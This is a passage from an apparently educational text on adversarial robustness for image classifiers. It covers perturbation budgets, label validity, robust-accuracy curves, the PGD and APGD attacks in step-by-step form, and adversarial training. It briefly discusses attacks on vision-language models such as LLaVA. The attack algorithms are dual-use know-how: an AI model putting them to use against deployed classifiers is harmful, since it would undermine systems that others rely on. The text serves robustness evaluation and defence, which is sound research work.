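A mid-grey pixel can change by up to ε in either direction, but a black or fully bright pixel can change in only one. This matters most for MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1. At a budget of 0.3, a blank pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a fully inked one can fall only to 0.7. A model could therefore recover a purely black-and-white digit by rounding every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1, which makes a budget of 0.3 much easier to defend against on MNIST than on photographs.

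The protection ends at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can set every pixel of any picture to the same mid-grey. A classifier gives that grey picture one label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy under attack is at most 10%. Mądry's group used this to question an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

Saving an attacked image adds another limit, because the attack computes fractional values and the file stores only 256 levels. Rounding moves each value by up to half the step between levels, and changes smaller than half a step disappear. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image would vanish. Truncating instead of rounding can shift a value by almost a whole step.

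If the original is an 8-bit image and ε is a whole number of steps of 1/255, such as 8/255, rounding never pushes the image out of the L-infinity ball. With ε = 0.03, which is 7.65 steps, a pixel changed by the full budget rounds to a change of 8 steps and exceeds it. The same can happen with the MNIST budget of 0.3, which is 76.5 steps. A tester can find out whether an attack would survive in a file by saving the image, reloading it, and checking both the prediction and the size of the change.

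### Which attackers a norm ball describes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined whether the norm ball describes any real attacker. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random test picture and adds a change of limited norm. They compared these rules with what attackers need. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally must get past a copyright filter, but can crop the video or add a thick border because viewers don't mind. A spammer needs the advertisement to remain readable, but can design the picture from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything.

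Gilmer et al. looked for a real product or system whose attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Attackers may benefit from subtlety, but they can usually make a more visible change instead. The best-known example, in which an attacker slightly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, is weak because the attacker could knock the sign over.

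They also object that norms are a poor measure of how visible a change is. People hardly notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but the shift can change pixels along a sharp black-and-white edge by the full brightness range, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget. An ε large enough to allow such shifts would also allow pictures that look obviously different.

Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM, was one of the co-authors. Seven months later he also co-wrote the main reply, with Carlini and colleagues. They argue that models that fail against these small perturbations will also fail under realistic attacks, and they insist that a claim about robustness must be falsifiable. One misclassified picture inside the ball refutes the claim that a model withstands every change up to 8/255, but the claim that it withstands every "unsuspicious" picture can't be tested this way until someone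 defines "unsuspicious".

The reply justifies using the ball for measurement. It doesn't show that a model with a higher score at 8/255 would stop more spammers or pirates. Gilmer's group had accepted that small changes are worth studying for reasons other than security.

### Does the ball preserve the true label?

The perturbation ball is a valid test of robustness only if every image inside it has the same correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered within the budget so that people see something different but the model's prediction stays the same. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the other classes for the most similar digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used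 it to alter the original within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| L-infinity budget | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The people were reliable on unmodified digits, all agreeing on 98 of 100. So at the usual MNIST budget, at least a fifth of the balls contained an image with a different true label.

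A model can still provably give the same label across such a ball. One published defence came with a proof of at least 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures at that budget, the model gave the original test label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made pictures, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it certified answers that people considered wrong. The rounding described above may explain this, since a model that rounds each pixel to black or white ignores faint strokes that a person reads as part of the digit.

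Robust training made this failure more common. Of the program's 21 successful pictures at 0.3, an undefended network matched the human labels on seven (33%), and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 matched them on none. The sample is small, but a broader test by Tramèr and colleagues supports the result, since networks trained at larger budgets matched human labels less often.

No simple norm ranks the similarity of images as people do. Suppose the nearest image with a different true label is at distance r from the original, while an altered version that keeps the original's label is farther away. A model trained to keep its prediction constant only up to a distance below r may still misclassify the altered version, and one trained to keep it constant beyond r misclassifies the image whose true label differs. Tramèr's group also proves that finding a distance without this flaw is as hard as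 solving the classification task, because such a distance would allow perfect classification by looking up the nearest labelled example.

*RobustBench* says robustness to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient. The MNIST results show that it is necessary only while the ball is small enough to preserve the label. In 2020, Tramèr's group cited evidence that this limit is somewhat higher for photographs than the usual budgets, such as 8/255. A patterned change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

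In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that attacks at 8/255 can produce images that people also mislabel. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and collected the 2,629 test images on which it failed. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. They counted an image as valid if at least two of these four labelled it correctly or one human did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the attacked images were invalid.

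In 39% of the invalid pictures, the classifier and most of the humans chose the same wrong class, so the attack apparently produced a recognisable new object. The other invalid pictures showed nothing clear. If people labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The group separately extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with computation and data, and that curve also levelled off near 90%.

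The human figure is a rough estimate from only three labellers, all from the research team. They saw the clean images after the attacked ones, which may have made the clean images easier to label and exaggerated the 25-point difference between the two. The figure could also overstate how well people withstand attacks, because the attack was designed to fool the classifier rather than humans.

It makes sense that this problem emerged late. An attack on a weak model succeeds with changes that mean nothing to people. Most such changes fail against a robust model, so the attack has to alter what the picture shows. Bartoldson's group cites an earlier experiment in which people were easier to fool with pictures made by attacking robust networks.

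A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 remains usable for most models, because invalid pictures made up about 7% of the test set, too few to explain why one classifier scores 45% and another 70%. They do matter when someone blames the model for the whole remaining gap to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the norm ball and removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark, which raises their own model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Tramèr and colleagues are more pessimistic and suspect that norm-bounded training can't produce models that withstand arbitrary adversarial examples. The case for 0.3 on MNIST is weaker, because people changed their labels for a fifth of the digits even though a fairly crude program had altered them.

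### Accuracy at many budgets

Since no single radius is clearly right, a tester can report robust accuracy over a range of them. If r(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify x, a perfect attack would give:

robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with r(x) > ε

Plotted against ε, accuracy under attack starts at the clean accuracy and cannot rise. The radius at which it crosses 50% is the median smallest change that causes an error, a useful summary for attacks that search for the smallest change instead of using a fixed budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting the full curve because accuracy at one chosen budget may not reflect how a model behaves overall. For example, the MNIST network from Mądry's group held up well at every L-infinity budget up to 0.3, the value used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly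 larger budgets. Reporting accuracy only at 0.3 would hide that drop.

The curve also tests the attack. Carlini and colleagues list several shapes that are impossible or suspicious:

- If accuracy rises as the budget grows, the attack is flawed.
- If accuracy stays above chance at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attack has missed the grey picture.
- If an attack with no limit on its budget doesn't reach 100% success, someone has applied it incorrectly.

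A defence called AI-Guardian failed these checks. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) notes that the defence's developers claimed attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with a budget of 2.0, twice the full pixel range. Their plots also showed the attack success rate falling at several points as the budget grew. A better attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0%, and made it predict a chosen wrong class 92% of the time with a budget of 0.25.

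The results of Fox's group are similarly suspect. One of its two models, Llama 3.2 Vision, answered 42.8% of questions correctly on clean pictures, 32.4% at 4/255 and 37.4% at 128/255. Fox and colleagues interpret the small drop at large budgets as greater robustness. Chance may explain part of the rise from 32.4% to 37.4%, since the test had 500 questions and a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, but a working attack should do far more damage with 32 times the budget. The other model, LLaVA, still scored 51.4% at 255/255, a budget that lets the attacker replace the photograph with any picture. The score need not reach zero, because a model can guess some answers without seeing the picture, but the attack probably missed pictures that would have lowered the score much further.

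An attack's success rate can also level off too early without ever falling. *SDM* reports that on CIFAR-100, the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeds on 89.03% of pictures at each of the two largest budgets. APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, reaches 99.96% on the same model. A tester who saw only the Carlini–Wagner results might conclude that about a tenth of the pictures are very hard to attack.

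A curve of accuracy against radius can fall smoothly, as it should, and still be far too high. Mądry's group reported that its MNIST network kept quite good accuracy under L2 attacks even at a radius of 4.5. Two years later, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reported an attack whose smallest L2 perturbations for that group's MNIST model had a median of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Half of the images therefore had an adversarial example within about a quarter of the radius at which the model had seemed robust.

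FGSM and PGD need a new run for each budget on the accuracy curve, although a binary search over ε for each image reduces the work. A tester can also count an image as misclassified at every larger budget once any attack has fooled the model on it. This gives a tighter estimate, but it hides any rise in accuracy at larger budgets, which would reveal a broken attack. Plotting the raw results first is safer.

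## Projected gradient descent

FGSM moves an image by the full budget using one gradient, computed at the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. If a step lands outside the norm ball, PGD replaces the result with the nearest point in the ball.

### The algorithm

PGD needs an image x with its correct label y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T. For the L-infinity norm and pixel values from 0 to 1, it runs as follows:

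1. Start: draw every entry of a change δ⁰ at random between −ε and ε, and set x⁰ to x + δ⁰, clipped to [0, 1].
2. Gradient: compute g = ∇_x L(θ, xᵗ, y) at the current image xᵗ.
3. Step: set u = xᵗ + α · sign(g).
4. Projection: set v_i = min(x_i + ε, max(x_i − ε, u_i)) for every input value i.
5. Clipping: set xᵗ⁺¹_i = min(1, max(0, v_i)) for every i.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until T steps are complete, then return xᵀ.

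For a pixel with value 250 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8 gives a ball from 242 to 258, but the valid range ends at 255. If the random start puts the pixel at 254 and the step is 2, a positive gradient entry moves it to 256, which is inside the ball but not a valid intensity, so clipping sets it to 255. If the next gradient entry is negative, the pixel drops to 253. FGSM can't reverse a pixel's direction because it moves each pixel only once.

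A targeted version uses the loss for the chosen class t in line 2 and subtracts the step in line 3. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so PGD with 20 steps requires about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

Mądry and colleagues print the formula with the gradient at the original x instead of at xᵗ, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019) does the same. This must be a mistake, because if the gradient were always taken at x, every step would have the same signs, and enough steps would lead to the same corner of the cube as FGSM.

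The attack climbs the loss, but its name comes from optimisation, where people usually state problems as minimisation. Gradient descent lowers a function by stepping against its gradient. Raising L is the same as lowering −L, and a step against the gradient of −L is a step along the gradient of L:

x − α · ∇_x(−L) = x + α · ∇_x L

Mądry and colleagues therefore describe the attack as PGD on the negative loss. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) mostly call it projected gradient ascent, but for their theorems they negate the loss and switch to "descent".

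### Steps and projections for each norm

Lines 3 and 4 depend on the norm. The best step d of size α is the one that makes the linear estimate of the gain, g_1 d_1 + … + g_n d_n, as large as possible. Under the L-infinity norm, the derivation is the same as for FGSM with α in place of ε, and the answer is α · sign(g). Under the L2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain:

g_1 d_1 + … + g_n d_n ≤ ‖g‖₂ · ‖d‖₂ ≤ α‖g‖₂

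The gain reaches this limit only if d points along g and has length α:

d = α · g / ‖g‖₂

Dividing the gradient g by its norm ‖g‖₂ makes every step the same length, however small the gradient is. The division fails if the gradient is zero, so programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator.

Let w = u − x be the total change after the step. The projection replaces w with the allowed change δ nearest to it in Euclidean distance. In the L-infinity ball, each δ_i can be anywhere from −ε to ε regardless of the other entries, so we can minimize each term of (w_1 − δ_1)² + … + (w_n − δ_n)² separately. Line 4 therefore keeps each entry of w that is between −ε and ε and moves any other entry to the nearer limit.

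In the L2 ball, a change no longer than ε stays as it is. If w is longer, the triangle inequality gives a minimum distance to any δ in the ball:

‖w − δ‖₂ ≥ ‖w‖₂ − ‖δ‖₂ ≥ ‖w‖₂ − ε

The change δ = ε · w/‖w‖₂ is exactly this far from w, so it is the nearest allowed change. The L2 projection therefore shortens w and keeps its direction. With ε = 0.5 and w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the L2 projection gives (0.3, 0.4) and the L-infinity projection gives (0.5, 0.5).

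Clipping comes after the projection, but it can't push the image back out of the ball. The original value x_i lies between 0 and 1. If v_i is above 1, clipping replaces it with 1, which is at least as close to x_i. The same holds for values below 0, so for every i:

|clip(v_i) − x_i| ≤ |v_i − x_i|

No entry of the change grows in absolute value, so neither its largest absolute entry nor its Euclidean length can grow. The argument assumes that the original image lies in the valid range, so it fails if a program clips normalised data to [0, 1].

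For the L-infinity norm, clipping before projecting gives the same result as projecting first. For L2, the order matters. Suppose an image has the two values (1, 0.5), the change is (0.6, 0.3) and the budget is 0.5. Projecting first shortens the change to about (0.45, 0.22), and clipping then reduces it to (0, 0.22). Clipping first gives (0, 0.3), which projection leaves unchanged because it is inside the ball. Both results are valid, but the first uses less of the budget.

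### A one-variable example

The single-input loss L(δ) = δ − 2δ², with a budget of ε = 1, shows why several steps can do better than one. Its derivative is 1 − 4δ, so the loss rises until δ = 0.25 and then falls.

The derivative at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM steps to δ = 1. The loss there is 1 − 2 = −1, so the attack has lowered the model's loss from its starting value of 0.

From the same starting point, PGD with a step of 0.25 moves to δ = 0.25, where the loss is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. The derivative there is 0, so PGD stays at this maximum. Starting from δ = −1, it reaches the same point in five steps. Starting from 0.1, it alternates between 0.1 and 0.35, with losses of 0.08 and 0.105, because each fixed step of 0.25 goes past the maximum. This is one reason to choose the step size carefully.

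With a budget of 0.25 or less, FGSM is optimal because the loss rises all the way to the edge of the budget. At a budget of 0.1, PGD's step to 0.25 overshoots, and the projection brings it back to 0.1, where FGSM also ends. Mądry and colleagues observed that in real networks, too, the loss at small budgets is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD.

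### PGD and the basic iterative method

The idea of repeating FGSM is older than the 2017 paper. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called it the basic iterative method (BIM). On the 0–255 pixel scale, it starts at the original image, x⁰ = x, and repeats:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Their Clip function keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255, so it combines lines 4 and 5. They used a step size of 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the ball. This gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16.

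In a comparison on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48, but larger budgets did not make BIM more effective.

PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random start. BIM gives the same result every time it runs on the same image and model, so repeating it is pointless. PGD starts from a new random point on each run, so it may find an adversarial example that an earlier run missed.

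Authors don't distinguish consistently between iterative FGSM and PGD. Mądry and colleagues describe multi-step FGSM as "essentially" PGD and credit Kurakin's group, but use a random start in their own experiments. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* cites only Kurakin's group for PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, credit both groups and define PGD with or without a random start. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also notes that some authors call iterative FGSM a PGD method. It attributes the name to projecting gradients to a ball, but the attack projects the altered image, not the gradient. A reader who wants to reproduce a "PGD" result therefore has to check whether the attack used a random start.

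### Training against PGD

Mądry and colleagues used PGD mainly to train robust networks. They posed training as a min-max problem, in which the weights must keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change to each image. Attacks approximate the inner maximum, which is the loss under that worst change. To generate training images, FGSM maximizes a linear approximation of the loss, while PGD searches the actual loss. If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change can fool the network on it. But PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss under PGD does not prove that the network is robust on that image.

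In each training step, the developer runs PGD on a batch of images from a new random start, computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss. Mądry's group saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because each image gets a new starting point the next time it comes up.

This update treats the perturbation δ as fixed, but the worst perturbation changes when the weights θ change, so it isn't obvious that the update lowers the worst-case loss. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" justifies it with Danskin's theorem, a classic result about functions defined as a maximum. If exactly one δ attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ equals the ordinary gradient at that δ, so a small enough step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

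The guarantee fails if several changes tie for the maximum. Suppose the network has one weight θ, the attacker can choose only δ = 1 or δ = −1, and the loss is θδ. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, and the two changes tie at θ = 0. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, so the update lowers θ, but the worst-case loss rises because δ = −1 is now the better attack. The 2017 paper states the corollary without excluding ties. Its proof shows only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, which doesn't imply that it falls in the opposite direction.

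"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that the conditions of Danskin's theorem don't strictly hold for its networks, because ReLU units aren't differentiable at zero and PGD finds only local maxima. It relies mainly on the experimental result that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

Network size also mattered, because a boundary that keeps whole cubes on the correct side is more complicated than one that separates only the original images. When the group trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict a single class for every input, although they could learn the task from ordinary images. Lack of capacity might also explain why Kurakin and colleagues had earlier gained no robustness from iterative adversarial training on ImageNet. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

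### Many starts, similar losses

A network's loss has many local maxima inside the ball, so PGD might stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on example images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the L-infinity ball and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

The final losses for each image were tightly concentrated, without extreme outliers, and were much lower in the adversarially trained networks. The runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the cube, and the angles between the changes were close to 90°. On the line between two maxima, the loss dropped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, so no single step along that gradient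 could have found them.

The group then attacked its trained networks. The MNIST network had trained against 40 PGD steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3.

| Attack on the MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The adversarially trained network looks very robust compared with a normally trained network of the same design, which had only 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. But the adversarially trained network's accuracy depends on how strong the attack is, and testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 6.3 points.

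On CIFAR-10, the group used a wide residual network, a budget of 8/255, and seven PGD steps of 2/255 in training.

| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images would score highest in any comparison that used only FGSM. It was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones (the label leaking described earlier), but it misclassified every test image under PGD. The PGD-trained network lost about 8 points of clean accuracy but still classified nearly half the images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

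### Does PGD represent all first-order attacks?

A first-order attack uses the loss and its gradient but no second derivatives. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is in effect the strongest such attack, so a network that withstands PGD will withstand every other first-order attack. If that were true, PGD alone would be enough to train and test a network.

Since 100,000 starts led to almost the same loss, the group inferred that better maxima, if they exist, are hard to find with gradients. Its own MNIST table weakens this inference. At 40 steps, using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, which means about 280 more of the 10,000 test digits were misclassified. A small difference in loss can decide whether an image near the decision boundary gets the right label, so attacks that reach similar losses do not necessarily succeed equally often.

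Theory supports only part of the premise. Deng and colleagues proved that, with high probability, PGD with small enough steps quickly gets close to a local maximum in an L2 ball. The proof covers a two-layer network with random, untrained weights and a squared-error loss. The number of hidden units must also grow like d^2.5 for d inputs, which is around 500 million for a CIFAR-10 picture, up to a constant factor. Other local maxima could still have a higher loss, although the theory suggests that smaller inputs make their losses more similar.

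From the concentration, the group conjectured that no other attack using input gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. Croce and Hein tested this with APGD, another gradient attack. On 1,000 test images for each of several robust networks, including the two from 2017, APGD reached a higher average cross-entropy loss than PGD with momentum, which they ran for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes. PGD's loss tended to level off too early at every step size.

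Croce and Hein attacked the released version of the 2017 CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, which combines two forms of APGD with FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack is a random search that uses only the model's scores. The network's accuracy under attack was 44.04%, slightly lower than the previously reported 47.04%.

For other defences the conjecture can fail completely, because PGD's success depends on the loss it maximises. When a model is almost certain of the correct class, every term of the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, and a computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. On one such CIFAR-10 defence, the first-order attack APGD left 79.67% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a loss based on the differences between logits. On another, the figures were 89.48% and 0.00%.

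The L2 results for Mądry's MNIST network, described earlier, are also evidence against the conjecture, because a later gradient attack found errors well inside the radius at which the network had appeared robust to PGD.

The argument's last premise is that attackers are limited to first-order methods. Mądry and colleagues compared this limit to cryptography's assumption that an attacker can do only a polynomial amount of computation. They reasoned that it is a fair model of current practice because practitioners train nearly all neural networks with first-order methods. They expected attackers without gradients to be weaker because such attackers have less information.

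That expectation was correct on CIFAR-10, where the 2017 network kept 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack and 44.28% under the best gradient attack. It was wrong on MNIST, where Square Attack reduced the network's accuracy to 88.56% and both forms of APGD reduced it only to 90.57%. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST defences, and Square Attack lowered accuracy the most on eight and tied for the largest drop on the ninth.

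The first layer of the 2017 MNIST network suggests a reason. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Followed by a ReLU, such a filter outputs zero for every pixel below a threshold. The gradient there is also zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move the pixel, whereas a random search can still move it past the threshold. PGD training apparently produced mild gradient masking along with real robustness.

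The argument is therefore much better as advice on training than on testing. Croce and Hein tested 16 non-randomised CIFAR-10 defences whose developers had claimed a higher robust accuracy at 8/255 than the 2017 network's. Under AutoAttack, nine stayed ahead of that network and seven fell behind it. The developers of those seven had relied on attacks that were too weak. PGD training held up, and the most robust defences in the evaluation were variations of it. More recent results are consistent with this. On the networks that Pan trained with a fast one-step method, the full AutoAttack suite found no errors beyond those APGD had already found.

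### Robust accuracy since 2017

The best results still come from adversarial training, but now with larger networks and far more data. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Croce and Hein measured 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack for a 2019 network trained with additional images, 15 points above the Mądry group's network. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2021 network at 66.10%.

In 2024, Bartoldson's group reported 73.71%, the highest figure among the works discussed here, though it may no longer be the record. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a web page that collects benchmark results, ranks a 2023 network first with 71.1%, but it lists only three models and omits the 2024 result, so it can't be used to check whether 73.71% has been beaten.

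These scores come from very large networks. With PreActResNet-18, a much smaller network common in research, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports the following results for training with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.95% |
| 12/255 | 33.30% |
| 16/255 | 22.29% |
| 32/255 | 11.48% |

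The last figure is close to the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of training reached only 23.78% at 8/255. Kurakin's group had failed on ImageNet, but Croce and Hein later measured 27.6% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a 2019 network with 63.4% clean accuracy.

Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary images than normally trained ones. In the sample of *VanillaBench* (2026), CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness at 8/255 have clean accuracies from 82% to 94% and robust accuracies from 27% to 64%. The benchmark's normally trained reference network reaches 99.44% on clean images. Differences in architecture explain part of the gap in clean accuracy, but *VanillaBench* also found a substantial loss when comparing networks of matching design.

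Researchers still use PGD alongside AutoAttack, a stronger test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports accuracy under FGSM and PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and adds AutoAttack as the most widely trusted measure.

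## Step size, number of steps, restarts and loss

Besides the budget, PGD requires a step size α, a number of steps T, a number of starting points and a loss. A poor choice makes the search miss adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy on the tested images can be higher than the true value. It can't be lower as long as the attack stays inside the norm ball.

### How far the steps can reach

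One L-infinity step changes each input value by at most α, so T steps change it by at most αT. An attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the ball only if:

αT ≥ ε

A random start may put a pixel at −ε when the most damaging change is +ε. To be able to reach every point of the ball from any start, the attack needs:

αT ≥ 2ε

The same conditions apply to L2, where each step has length α and projection never makes it longer. If αT is below ε, an attack that starts from the original image tests only the smaller budget αT. The three-step attack that failed to reveal the collapse in Pan's 2026 training run took steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 6/255 when the budget was 8/255. This shortfall probably explains only part of the failure, because ten-step PGD found many more errors.

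The web page *adversarial attacks pytorch* shows sample code for torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and four steps, so αT equals ε. If the attack starts from the original image, a pixel can change by the full ε only if its gradient entry has the same sign at all four steps. If the sign differs at even one step, the pixel ends at most 4/255 from its original value.

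With a random start, these settings fall short even when the gradient never changes. Suppose that raising a certain pixel always raises the loss. Its starting change is equally likely to be anywhere from −8/255 to 8/255. Four steps take it to the upper edge if it starts at 0 or above, and otherwise to its starting value plus 8/255. The average final change is 6/255, so on a linear loss this attack gains only three quarters of what a single FGSM step gains. For any αT up to 2ε, the average shortfall is:

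(2ε − αT)² / (4ε)

Four PGD steps are enough to demonstrate a function call, but a tester who uses only four in an evaluation may well overestimate a model's robustness.

Many testers set the step size α to 2.5ε/T, where T is the number of steps. The rule comes from a revised version of the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues, who used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 so that PGD could reach the boundary of the ε-ball from any starting point and still move along it. The steps total 2.5ε, and crossing the whole ball takes at most 2ε. With 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, the rule gives a step size of 1/255.

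The group's training attacks did not meet the stricter condition. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 cover 0.4, but crossing the ball takes 0.6. On CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2/255 cover 14/255, but crossing takes 16/255. The CIFAR-10 shortfall is tiny, since by the formula above the average loss is about an eighth of a brightness step. Using 20 steps instead of seven lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about four points, probably because the attack computed more gradients rather than because it could reach farther.

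Even if the steps are long enough in total to reach the edge of the ε-ball, the attack may not be good, because the steps may point in different directions. If their directions were unrelated, T steps of L2 length α would move the image only about α√T from its starting point. For 100 steps under the 2.5 rule, that is a quarter of ε. Real gradients are usually better aligned than this, but the less aligned they are, the larger α has to be.

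The group's L2 attacks on its MNIST network, described earlier, could move far enough but still failed. In the revised version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that PGD overestimates the network's L2 robustness. A gradient-free attack found the network far less robust, and they suspect that the threshold filters in its first layer mask the gradients PGD uses.

### When a fixed step never settles

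The one-variable loss L(δ) = δ − 2δ², with a budget of 1, has its maximum of 0.125 at δ = 0.25. With a step of 0.4, PGD moves from 0 to 0.4. The derivative there is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the next step returns to 0, and the attack keeps alternating between these two points. Three steps satisfy the reach condition from the centre, but more steps bring the attack no closer to the maximum. If the attack returns its last point, it returns the original input after any even number of steps, with a loss of 0.

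An attack that remembers its best point would return δ = 0.4, with a loss of 0.08. If it also halves the step whenever it stops improving, and continues from the best point, it finds the maximum:

| Step size | Points visited | Best point so far | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0, … | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, … | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, … | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.2, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

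*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last point even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. The tester then records a failure although the attack had succeeded.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein built both repairs into Auto-PGD (APGD), whose only free setting is the number of steps N. It works as follows:

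1. The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball in one move.
2. Each update goes three quarters of the way to the point that ordinary PGD would choose and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum steadies the large early steps.
3. At fixed checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
4. It also halves the step size if it didn't do so at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then.
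5. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the N steps. Each later interval is 3% of N shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6% of N. For N = 100, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves its step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, its final step size is ε/64. The long first phase lets the attack explore the ball before concentrating on one part of it.

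This schedule depends on the total number of steps, N, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a 100-step run. With a larger N, APGD explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. With a fixed step size, PGD's loss levels off early, so Croce and Hein consider the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

They compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy, APGD left a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which a constant step of 2ε worked best. The averages over all the models show how much the step rule and the loss each matter:

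| Loss | Robust accuracy under the best single version of PGD | Robust accuracy under APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Difference of logits | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits, rescaled | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing a well-chosen fixed step with APGD's schedule lowered the average by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy lowered it by four or five. The schedule would help more if the fixed step were badly chosen, but a tester with time for only one improvement should probably try another loss first.

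### Restarts and targets

If PGD fools the model on a given image from a random start with probability q, then R independent starts succeed with probability:

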